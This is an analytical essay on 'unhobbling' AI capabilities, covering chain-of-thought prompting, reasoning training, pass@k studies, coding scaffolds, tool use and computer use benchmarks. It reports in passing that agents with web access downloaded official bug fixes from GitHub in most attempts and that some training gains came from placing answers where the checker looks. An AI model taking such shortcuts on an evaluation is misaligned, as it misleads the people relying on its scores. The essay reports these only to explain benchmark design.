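A program can include a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's weights, all compressed. A very short program can't contain the skill itself, so if one is enough, most of the skill must already be in the model.

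In one experiment, open base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) brought the largest of them, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. Because 545 bytes is too little to teach arithmetic and algebra, this is evidence of latent ability. It is much better evidence than GPT-4's rise on MATH, because the model is open and the size of the addition is known.

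The same experiments also give the other side some support. With SmolLM3, a smaller model, the best score Vergara-Browne and colleagues got from the base model was 58.4% on GSM8K, using a program of about 6 gigabytes. The post-trained version reached 82.8%. They emphasise that post-training makes good performance much easier to reach, but here it also raised their best score by 24 points. Better methods might have got those points from the base model, since the experiments can only show that a program of a given length is sufficient. But the developers had also included GSM8K's training problems in SmolLM3's post-training, so some of the gain may be ordinary learning. The gain is about as large as GPT-4's on MATH, and it's hard to say how much of it was elicitation, even with an open model and known training data.

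How well post-training works probably depends on what a developer wants to add. A model can learn a format from very few examples. Post-training is less suited to adding facts, and *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that forcing new knowledge into a model by fine-tuning makes it hallucinate more. Reasoning lies somewhere in between, and developers now mostly train it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Josh McGrath of OpenAI, in Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1*, describes this as the same family of methods as RLHF with different data. Such training can widen the range of problems a model solves, as *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found with early versions of a model. It still worked best where the base model already solved more of the problems in repeated attempts.

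## Chain of thought and longer thinking at run time

In his main example of unhobbling, Aschenbrenner compares a model that can't write out its working to a person who has to answer a hard maths problem at once. A model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token it writes, so if it has to start with the answer, it can't write down intermediate results first. Chain of thought lets it do so. In 2022 researchers showed that changing the prompt was enough to produce this. The evidence is much cleaner than the evidence on RLHF because the method involved no extra training whose effect had to be separated out.

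### Two experiments with prompts

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed models eight maths problems with answers, followed by a new problem to solve. In the standard prompt each example had only its answer. In the other prompt a few sentences of working came first. They fine-tuned nothing, so any difference in score came from the prompt. These were some of the results on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems:

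| Model | Answers only | With working |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM (540 billion parameters) | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Codex | 19.7% | 63.1% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| UL2 (20 billion) | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| LaMDA (8 billion) | 3.2% | 1.6% |

With eight examples in its prompt, PaLM beat the previous best score of 55%, which came from a GPT-3 that researchers had fine-tuned for these problems and paired with a verifier.

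Unhobbling doesn't help a model that lacks the underlying ability. Writing out the working made most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters perform worse, because their steps were fluent but illogical.

Wei and colleagues also ran the equations in the models' working through a calculator. The calculator added only 1.7 points for PaLM, compared with 39 from the working itself. It added 2.5 points for UL2, which had gained almost nothing from the working.

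The model seems to need the steps themselves, written in words before the answer. To test whether the working helps only by allowing more computation before the answer, the researchers had models write a row of dots as long as the equation they needed. Scores stayed about the same as without any working. To test whether the prompt helps only by reminding the model of relevant knowledge, they had models write the working after the answer, and that didn't help either.

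In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) left out worked examples, which might themselves teach a model something. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its reasoning, and then prompted it again for the final answer. With a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of simpler arithmetic problems. Giving the model eight examples with answers but no working reached only 15.6% and 33.8%. PaLM, which had no such instruction training, rose from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K, so the effect doesn't depend on that training. Worked examples still did better than the single sentence.

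The sentence didn't help with commonsense questions. Nearly all of the apparent gain on StrategyQA, whose questions require combining several facts, came from a bad baseline. Accuracy rose from 12.7% to 54.8% with the sentence, but when Kojima and colleagues reworded the request for the final answer, the model got 54.3% with no reasoning. The same change raised the MultiArith baseline to only 22.7%, so it doesn't explain the arithmetic gains.

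The wording of a prompt also affects how well a model performs. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022), the same model scored 57.5% on MultiArith with "Let's think" and 82.0% with a longer sentence found by an automatic search. Wei and his co-authors tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of them couldn't write a chain-of-thought prompt that worked, but with a third co-author's prompt the model solved the task perfectly. Without that prompt, they might have concluded that the model couldn't do it. They wrote that standard prompting "only provides a lower bound" on what a model can do.

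Chain of thought fits Aschenbrenner's definition better than anything else on his list, because the handicap was obvious, the weights stayed the same, and the model got no tool. The gain from it depends heavily on the task, with the 2023 survey's compute-equivalent gains ranging from barely above one to above nine. Chain of thought also requires the model to write more each time someone uses it.

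### From minutes to months

If a few hundred tokens of working help this much, a few million might help far more. Situational Awareness translates tokens into human working time, at 100 tokens a minute and 40 hours a week:

| Tokens the model can use | Equivalent working time | Increase in test-time compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds (GPT-4) | A few minutes | none |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 1 OOM |
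| Tens of thousands | Half a working day | 2 OOMs |
| Hundreds of thousands | A working week | 3 OOMs |
| Millions | Several months | 4 OOMs |

The arithmetic is roughly right. A 40-hour week comes to 240,000 tokens, and a million tokens is a little over four weeks of work, so "several months" would take several million tokens.

The table's rows below the first make up the "test-time compute overhang". Aschenbrenner wrote that longer context windows had mostly helped models to read more, and that a model writing at length still went "off the rails" or got stuck. The table also assumes that the millionth token is as useful as the hundredth. People's effort isn't equally useful throughout a long task either, but they usually notice when they are stuck.

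### What the Hex study measured

Aschenbrenner estimated the effect of those 4 OOMs from a study by Andy Jones, who had also written the 2020 post on AI overhangs. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones trained programs to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. In each program, a neural network suggests moves and a tree search looks ahead through the possible continuations. A larger tree uses more test-time compute.

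Jones trained his networks with trees of 64 positions, then tested some of them on a 9 × 9 board with trees of 1 to 512. He found that ten times more training could replace about 15 times more search. Since 15 is about 10<sup>1.2</sup>, 1.2 OOMs of search are worth 1 OOM of training. For language models the sum would be

4 OOMs of test-time compute ÷ 1.2 ≈ 3.3 OOMs of training compute

which Aschenbrenner gave as 3.

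He was careful to write "if a similar relationship held", which is a large assumption. Going from 1 position to 512 is an increase of only 2.7 OOMs, so the calculation extends the trade-off well past the range Jones tested. It also assumes continued gains, although each network's playing strength followed an S-shaped curve as its tree grew. Finally, Jones limited training on the largest board to about 10<sup>17</sup> operations, whereas training GPT-4 took around 80 million times as many, even on the low estimate.

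Tree search is also very different from a train of thought. The rules of Hex determine which positions can follow and who has won, so the program can check where each line of play leads. GPT-4 had no comparable way to check where a line of thought would lead in a research project. The comparison depends on that ability, which developers still had to unlock.

Jones offered a reason why search might be a good substitute for training in general. Search only has to find a good move for the current position, while training has to improve play across all positions. Similarly, a model that works on one problem at a time only has to find a good answer to that problem.

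### Small wins or a new kind of training

In the main text, Aschenbrenner thought unlocking longer thinking might take only "relatively small" algorithmic wins, such as a little reinforcement learning to teach a model to plan, search among solutions and notice its own mistakes. But in his footnote on month-long reasoning, he expected it to need a new kind of training.

Both can be right if "small" describes the compute and "new" describes the method, but they lead to different expectations. If the model already has the skill, a better prompt might bring it out, and anyone can write one. If the model has to learn the skill, only a developer with the weights can train it, and that training might get more expensive over time.

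In September 2024, three months after the essay, OpenAI released o1, a model trained through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. Researchers call this kind of training "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The model writes several solutions to a problem, often eight, and a program checks each one by comparing the final answer with the known answer or by running tests on the code. Each solution gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely.

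So the footnote was right about the method, and the main text was, at least at first, right about the cost. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the new techniques, tripling the small post-training budget helped at least as much as tripling the large pre-training one. Epoch AI gives the example of a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of older post-training. Spending the $2 million on reasoning training instead would give the same performance with only $20 million of pre-training.

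Epoch AI used this to explain why OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and didn't have the time, the data or the spare compute for experiments that it needed to apply the new training to a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it focused on post-training a smaller one. The compute figures are estimates, but if they are right, OpenAI chose unhobbling over a bigger base model.

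Scaling up reasoning training was cheap only while it made up a small share of the total training budget. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale it up tenfold every four months. At that rate, a reasoning budget that starts at 1% of the pre-training budget would match it in eight months, and every further increase would be about as expensive as scaling up the whole training run. In September 2025, Epoch AI doubted that such growth could continue for much more than a year.

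### Better training or longer thinking

Reasoning training makes a model better at reasoning for a given number of tokens, and it also lets the model make good use of many more tokens. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argued in October 2025 that the second effect is much larger. In his example, a reasoning model did somewhat better than its base model when their chains of thought were the same length, but most of the improvement came from using chains about 30 times as long.

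He also compared two curves OpenAI published with o1, both for AIME, a mathematics competition. Letting the model think for 100 times as long raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. By his reading, reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as longer thinking for the same improvement. He concluded that progress would depend increasingly on longer thinking, which a company has to pay for every time someone uses the model.

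Ord relied on a few company charts, mostly about mathematics, and some had no numbers on the compute axis. The slopes could differ for other kinds of work. The gain is also hard to divide between the two effects, because the base model couldn't have used the longer chains without the training. Aschenbrenner would probably count all of the gain as unhobbling, since he expected training to unlock the overhang and test-time compute to produce the rest of the gain.

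These numbers allow a rough check on the Hex comparison. Making chains 30 times as long is an increase of about 1.5 OOMs, which at Jones's exchange rate should be worth around 18 times as much training compute. Epoch AI's central estimate of the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning models was about 10 times, which is fairly close for a prediction based on a board game. But the chain-length figure and Epoch AI's estimate come from different models, the estimate is very uncertain, and 1.5 OOMs is far short of 4.

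### How long a task models can finish

METR's "time horizon" is closer to what the essay's table was meant to predict. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. (METR's example protocol from 2024 used "horizon" for a different calculation.) In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR estimated it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May METR added an estimate of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

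GPT-4's 3.5 minutes matches the first row of the essay's table, and GPT-5's time is close to half a working day. Sixteen hours is two working days, so by this measure models had passed the third row by spring 2026 but hadn't been shown to reach the fourth. These tests can't measure how far past 16 hours the best models are.

The horizon doubled about every 89 days from 2024 onwards, compared with about 196 days over the whole period since 2019. This is consistent with reasoning training having sped up progress, but doesn't prove it, because the models were also built on different base models and developers were improving how models use tools on long tasks. The horizon is also based on a 50% success rate, which is a low standard for a co-worker expected to work independently for a week.

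### Whether the base model could already do it

If reasoning training only unlocks abilities, the base model should be able to solve the same problems now and then. Yue and his co-authors tested this with a measure called pass@k. They let a model attempt a problem *k* times and count it as solved if at least one attempt is correct. For a model that succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>

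A model that gets a problem right 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%. Pass@*k* with a large *k* therefore picks up abilities that a normal test would miss.

They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that had gone through RLVR. The trained versions did better when *k* was small, but the base models overtook them as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at *k* = 128. On AIME, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could.

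With that many attempts, a model might guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one solution used sound reasoning. Results on programming problems, where guessing almost never works, followed the same pattern.

This is strong support for calling such training unhobbling. The base model already had the ability, but showed it so rarely that it was useless to anyone who couldn't check hundreds of answers. Training a model to imitate a stronger one did add ability, though. A small model that learned from a stronger model's written reasoning beat its own base model at every *k*. The experiments used fairly small training runs, and Yue and his co-authors left open whether much larger ones would go beyond the base model.

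Others got different results, and *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) called the evidence "sharply divided". In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (June 2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what this means. They point out that training usually takes eight attempts at each problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256 and can only make the model repeat the solutions it already produces most often, so it loses some of the unusual ones that solve other problems.

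They followed the problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems were no longer solved, so the total number solved fell. They then trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts. With no correct solutions to imitate, the model could learn only which attempts to avoid. Even so, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

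That shows that a falling total can hide new successes, but it is weaker evidence that the abilities are new. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts about three times in four, so some of the "unsolvable" problems may have been solvable all along. The gains are also small. With Chen and colleagues' full method, pass@256 was level with the base model or up to 0.4 points higher on three of four benchmarks. On the fourth, AIME 2025, it rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. They acknowledge that they tested only one size of model.

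They also noticed that some of the improvement from short training runs came from models learning to put the final answer where the checking program looks for it, which has little to do with reasoning. RLHF did something similar for GPT-3.

### Whether reasoning training is still unhobbling

The first reasoning models fit the category of unhobbling well. Aschenbrenner's list of handicaps included that models "still mostly don't think before they speak", and OpenAI removed this handicap in o1 with a small amount of extra training. Evidence from open models suggests that this training mostly helped the model reliably solve problems it could already solve occasionally.

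This is much harder to say of reasoning training at its later scale. Aschenbrenner said that unhobbling "often" takes only a fraction of pre-training compute, but Ord read a chart xAI published in July 2025 as showing that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. At that scale, the essay's categories overlap. The same chips would count under both physical compute and unhobbling, so a forecaster who adds the two would count part of the progress twice. It makes more sense to treat training on that scale as a second kind of large training run, with its own costs and trend, and to keep "unhobbling" for the low-compute step that first made long reasoning possible.

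It is still unknown whether the largest runs also teach new abilities. Finding out would require repeating the pass@k comparison on a leading model and its base model, but the companies that train the leading closed models don't release their base models.

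## Scaffolding, tools and computer access

A model only produces text, however long it thinks. It can't open a file, run a program or look up today's news unless something outside the model does it. Aschenbrenner's essay describes three remedies, from narrowest to broadest. The first is a scaffold, a program that organises the model's steps. The second adds individual tools that the model can call, such as a calculator or a search engine. The third is a whole computer, which the model operates through screen, keyboard and mouse.

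In practice, scaffolding, tools and computer access overlap. A model can't use a tool without a scaffold to carry out its calls. The command line is a single tool, but it gives a model most of what a computer can do, as long as the work can be done in text. It is the only tool that mini-SWE-agent, an open scaffold for programming, gives the model.

### One bug, step by step

Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) has a good example of an agent at work. Cognition makes Devin, a software-engineering agent, and the report follows it as it fixes a bug in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. Cognition doesn't explain how Devin works inside, but its actions fit the loop that most scaffolds run:

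1. The scaffold sends the model its instructions, the bug report and a list of tools.
2. The model replies with an action, such as opening a file. The scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the conversation, so the model can read it before choosing its next action.
3. The model edits the code. Devin followed the bug report to the letter and added a line that used a variable the program hadn't defined yet.
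4. The model checks its work. Devin took the test code from the bug report, put it in the project's test file, ran it and got errors.
5. The model uses the errors to correct itself. Devin changed the file, ran the tests again and stopped when they passed.

Devin got an error message showing that its first attempt was wrong. A model that has to write the whole fix in one go gets no such message, so it would have to predict what the program will do without running it, which is hard for people too.

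Some scaffolds add steps to this loop. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes the two scaffolds METR mostly uses. ReAct runs the plain loop. In Triframe, one copy of the model first suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated one.

### The essay's two pieces of evidence

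Situational Awareness claims that "simple scaffolding" lets GPT-3.5 outperform a plain GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 solved 67.0% of them and GPT-3.5 solved 48.1%, so the scaffold had to add about 19 points. LATS, the tree-searching agent in the 2023 survey, did close that gap, but it is complex and expensive to run, and GPT-4 had only one attempt. The essay doesn't name its scaffold, so a simpler one may also have worked.

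HumanEval also makes it unusually easy to search for solutions, because each problem asks for a self-contained function that an agent can run and test in moments. SWE-bench, the subject of the essay's other claim, is much closer to real programming. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. For each one, a system has to change the project's code so that its tests pass, including at least one that failed before.

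An average project has 438,000 lines of code, far more than a model could read at once. Jimenez and colleagues therefore either had a search program pick files for the model or gave it exactly the files that human programmers had changed. The model then wrote its changes in one go, without running any code.

According to Situational Awareness, GPT-4 solves about 2% of these problems, but "with Devin's agent scaffolding it jumps to 14-23%". The original reports give these figures:

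| System | What it had to work with | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | The exact files to edit | A random quarter | 1.74% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Files picked by a search program | Full benchmark | 1.31% |
| Devin | The whole project and a computer to run it | 570 | 13.86% |
| Devin | The same, plus the tests that decide success | 100 | 23% |

Devin's 23% doesn't belong in the comparison because Devin could see the tests it had to pass. Cognition itself called the result "incomparable" with other scores on the benchmark.

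Comparing GPT-4's 1.74% with Devin's 13.86% is fairer, but the test conditions still differed. GPT-4 was given the files to edit, while Devin had to find them. Devin could explore the project, run code and try again for up to 45 minutes, which is the difference the essay is trying to measure. More importantly, Cognition's report doesn't name the models inside Devin. If they weren't plain GPT-4, some of the gain came from a better model.

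SWE-agent, an open scaffold that John Yang and colleagues published in 2024, allows a better comparison. Several of its developers had also built SWE-bench. SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo solved about 12.5% of the full SWE-bench, compared with 1.31% for GPT-4 Turbo without the loop. So the essay's lower figure was about right, although its own evidence couldn't establish it.

Part of this gain is unhobbling in a very literal sense. A model that writes its changes in one go has to put them in a strict format, and GPT-4 managed this for only 34% of the problems, even when it had the right files. If its other attempts had been just as good apart from the format, it would have scored about

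1.74% ÷ 0.34 ≈ 5%

which is still well below what the agents reached. GPT-4 also had trouble finding the relevant lines. When Jimenez and colleagues cut the files down to the lines that needed changing and 15 lines on either side, it solved 3.4%. An agent can deal with both handicaps by editing files directly and searching for what it needs.

### The 2025 dispute over coding agents

By 2025 companies were selling dedicated coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code. In an online debate about overhangs that year, one participant argued that these agents performed much better than the underlying models alone, mainly because of their scaffolding. If so, anyone who tests a model in a basic scaffold will miss abilities it already has. Asked for evidence, the participant replied that these products existed for a reason.

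On the opposing view, the developers' training deserves most of the credit. Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on SWE-bench in a minimal scaffold with only a command line, against 74% in a fuller one. Companies also advertised SWE-bench scores when they released models, but not when they released Cursor or Claude Code. METR's GPT-4 experiment supported this view too.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports a similar score, 73.2%, for Opus 4 in a version of SWE-agent with extra tools. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 49.0% in that scaffold. Using the newer model therefore raised the score by about 24 points, while giving the same model a fuller scaffold raised it by about 7.

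This is a good argument against large hidden reserves of capability in programming, which developers have trained models for especially hard. It doesn't show that scaffolding is unimportant, because even the minimal scaffold runs the whole loop, letting Opus 4 read files, run tests and try again. The essay compared a model inside a loop with a model outside one, while the 2025 dispute was about two loops. Having a loop could still bring a large gain even if the difference between two good ones is small.

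The choice of scaffold also seems to matter less than it used to. In the survey, GPT-4o scores 23.2% in one scaffold and 38.8% in another. Opus 4.5 scores 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, which is roughly 100 lines of Python, and 77.6% in the much more elaborate OpenHands. However, these scores come from separate reports, and the teams may have tested under different conditions.

Another participant in these debates doubted that success in a scaffold always shows what the model can do. If a programmer splits a task into easy pieces, has the model attempt each one many times and passes the remaining failures to a person, the programmer may have done the hard part. This is a fair objection to some elaborate systems, but not to mini-SWE-agent. Its hundred lines of general-purpose code can't contain much knowledge of how to fix bugs, so nearly all of the skill must be in the model.

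### One model in several scaffolds

In February 2026 METR tested whether its own scaffolds were holding models back. It ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and compared their time horizons with those from ReAct and Triframe. When METR resampled the results many times to see how far chance could explain them, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

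METR's tasks may not suit these products, which people mostly use interactively. For example, GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering more help to a user who wasn't there. METR also thought small changes, such as prompting the agent not to give up early, might moderately improve the results.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, added a control that most comparisons lack. They ran seven models in three scaffolds, then repeated many of the runs with nothing changed to see how much scores vary by chance. These are some of their results on the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench. Each number is the problems solved in one run:

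| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |

In the median comparison, moving a model to a different scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of the problems, the same share as repeating a run in the same scaffold. Switching to a different model changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 mostly easier problems, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models.

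*Position* (2026), a paper critical of coding benchmarks, cites reports that Opus 4.5's score changed by 4 to 10 points depending on the scaffold. Some of that difference may be run-to-run variation. As a control, Liu and Han cite a study in which ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points.

Some differences were larger than chance would explain, but no scaffold was best for every model. OpenCode did well with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard problems. With Qwen3.8-27B, it trailed both other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the larger set, probably because Claude Code prompts the model to continue when a response hits the length limit and OpenCode doesn't. Raising the limit recovered some of the lost problems, though the improvement wasn't statistically significant. Losing a problem to the length limit would count as a spurious failure under METR's guidelines.

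Two other studies from October 2026 found similar results. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open models on 642 programming tasks in three scaffolds. The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) tested whether agents can make software run faster. The best model beat the worst by 12.7 points, while the best scaffold led the others by about 3 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

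Scaffolds differ much more in token use than in pass rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. For the same model, pass rates were at most 8 points apart, but the highest token use per solved task was about 40 times the lowest. One reason is that some scaffolds send much more text with every step. Liu and Han counted 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent.

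Gundlach, Brown and colleagues make the best case that scaffolds matter. They used results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records accuracy and cost. After adjusting for price, they found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance than models did. In some cases, switching from a general scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

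That result is more consistent with the other studies than it seems. Gundlach and his co-authors adjust for price, so a scaffold that wastes tokens looks worse even if it solves as many problems. They also mostly compare specialised scaffolds with a single general one, which requires the model to write Python code for every action, even a web search. They acknowledge that another baseline would give different results. A clumsy scaffold can clearly hold a model back, but Liu and Han compared three polished ones.

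CORE-Bench Hard tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, and its first scaffold was too weak. According to *CORE-Bench Hard*, the test's page on the same leaderboard, Opus 4.5 did drastically better in Claude Code than in the organisers' own scaffold, especially after they corrected some grading errors. The organisers then declared the benchmark solved. The model also mattered, as Opus 4.5 scored 77.78% in Claude Code and the slightly older Opus 4.1 only 42.22%, according to *Claude Code*, another page on the leaderboard.

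Training may be one reason why polished scaffolds now differ so little. A model that has practised the loop thousands of times needs less help from the program around it. Practice in one scaffold can also make a model worse in others. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another, while the base models varied far less. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that Anthropic could gain an advantage by training Claude inside Claude Code. Liu and Han found little sign of such an advantage in Opus 5.5, which did about as well in the other two scaffolds. If models learn to plan and check their work in training, some of what the essay lists as scaffolding has become post-training.

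Scaffolds may matter more where developers have trained models less. When Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop, the company blamed many of the model's mistakes on missing scaffolding, including a lack of easy-to-use business tools. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for building financial models in spreadsheets, GPT-6 Astra passes 15.8% of the tasks in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT, though the difference is only eight of the 101 tasks.

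### What a tool adds

Scaffolding can unlock an ability in the strict sense, because a loop may just rearrange what the model could already do. Tools are different, some more than others.

A calculator is the mildest form of tool access. A model could in principle do long multiplication by writing out every step, so the calculator mostly saves tokens and prevents slips. The gain is small if arithmetic isn't the main difficulty, as with PaLM on school maths problems.

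A browser gives a model information that it can't deduce from what it learned in pre-training, such as this morning's news or the contents of a company's files. Better prompting or longer reasoning can't supply missing information. For example, one problem in Cognition's test-assisted experiment required an error message with an exact wording, and Cognition points out that nobody could produce it without already knowing the wording. Devin solved the problem once it had the test.

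Liu and Han found an extreme version of this. In their early runs the agents had web access, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix for the bug from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the agents' internet access, because a score under those conditions is a poor measure of a model's ability to repair software. For a user who just wants a working program, downloading the fix would often be the right thing to do.

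The essay's definition needs the words "giving them tools" because "unlocking latent capabilities" covers the skill of searching but not the search results. Without those words, the category would exclude browsers and computer access, along with part of Devin's improvement, since Devin relied on a real computer to find out when its code was wrong. Calling all of this latent ability, on the grounds that the model always had the potential to use such tools, would extend the term to anything a machine could do for the model. The term would then no longer distinguish what is in the model from what isn't.

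The wider definition also has a drawback. If a model with a browser answers more questions than one without, the difference doesn't measure how much knowledge the model already had but wasn't using.

### Using a whole computer

Aschenbrenner called computer use "perhaps the most straightforward" of his three steps towards an AI co-worker. Early unhobbling had taught models to use tools one at a time. He expected developers to cover the remaining tools "in one fell swoop" by letting multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, use a computer as a person does.

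Computer access is attractive because one connection works for every program, so nobody has to build separate tools for the calendar, the spreadsheet and the company's old booking system. The model works in the same loop as in programming. The scaffold sends it a picture of the screen, and the model replies with an action, such as a click at a certain position or some text to type. The scaffold then carries out the action and sends a new picture.

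Models were bad at using computers when the essay came out. In April 2024, Tianbao Xie and colleagues published OSWorld, a test with 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs and websites. People completed about 72% of the tasks, and the best model completed about 12%. The test gave the models control of a computer, and some of them could already process images, so lack of access was clearly not their only limitation.

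In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer, the first such public system from a leading AI company. It scored 14.9% on OSWorld using only screenshots, about twice the score of the next-best screenshot-only system. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser in the same way, and reported that the model behind it scored 38.1% on OSWorld.

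Computer use required new training as well as access to a computer, and Anthropic and OpenAI both trained their models specifically for it. Anthropic said that training Claude to count pixels accurately was critical, because Claude has to work out how many pixels to move the cursor in each direction. OpenAI combined GPT-4o's vision with reinforcement learning and trained the model to work with buttons, menus and text fields.

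Anthropic trained Claude on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and was surprised by how quickly it generalised to others. This supports the idea that the model already had most of the abilities it needed. It could read, interpret images and plan, but had to learn to turn a plan into clicks. Neither company's announcement gives the amount of compute used, so it is hard to say whether this was the small addition Aschenbrenner had in mind or a large training programme.

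By 2026 computer use was much better but still unreliable on long tasks. In June 2026 Yuan and colleagues reported that the best agent on OSWorld 2.0, a newer test, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. In September OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but that figure includes partial credit, so the two aren't comparable. An agent that got seven of ten steps right in every task would score 70% with partial credit without finishing any of them. Astra is a newer model and may well complete more tasks than the agents from June, but the 72.6% doesn't show how many.

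That 72.6% is also not comparable with the 72% that people scored on the original OSWorld, because the tasks and scoring differ. For the same reason, the drop from 38.1% in 2025 to 20.6% in 2026 doesn't mean that agents got worse.

Aschenbrenner was right that a general way to use computers would arrive soon; it took only four months. His "one fell swoop" was too optimistic, because after two more years of work, agents still failed to finish most tasks on a demanding test. The full-completion score matters more to an employer, because when a co-worker finishes only most of an expense report, someone else has to find out what is missing.

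Agents progressed faster on tasks they could do without a graphical interface. Opus 5.5 solved 37 of the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified problems using only a command line. One participant in the 2025 debates called graphical computer use unnatural for a model and wasteful of tokens, and guessed that Anthropic had put less effort into it than into coding, which earned the company much more money. Command lines also suit language models better because commands and results are both text. Much of the benefit Aschenbrenner expected from giving models a computer therefore came through the command line, which most office workers never use.

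## Long context and memory

A model with a computer can open files, but it can only work with as much text as fits in its context window. The window has to hold the model's instructions, any documents, the conversation so far and its own reasoning. When the task ends, the contents are gone and the model's weights are unchanged, so it needs some form of memory to carry information to the next task. Situational Awareness describes longer windows as an achievement and says models still lacked long-term memory.

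The context window grew from 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to 32,000 in GPT-4 and over a million in Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 500-fold increase in under four years, then largely stopped growing. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI reached a million tokens with GPT-4.1, went back to 256,000 with GPT-5.2 and returned to a million with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Prices did change, however, and Willison (2026) noted that month that Anthropic was charging its standard rate across the full million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while OpenAI and Google charged more for prompts above 272,000 and 200,000 tokens, respectively.

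### The onboarding problem

Aschenbrenner's "onboarding problem" is that GPT-4 was like a clever new employee five minutes into the job. A month later the same employee is quite useful, without having become more intelligent. He suggested that a very long context could give a model the background an employee picks up in that month, and called this "a huge unlock".

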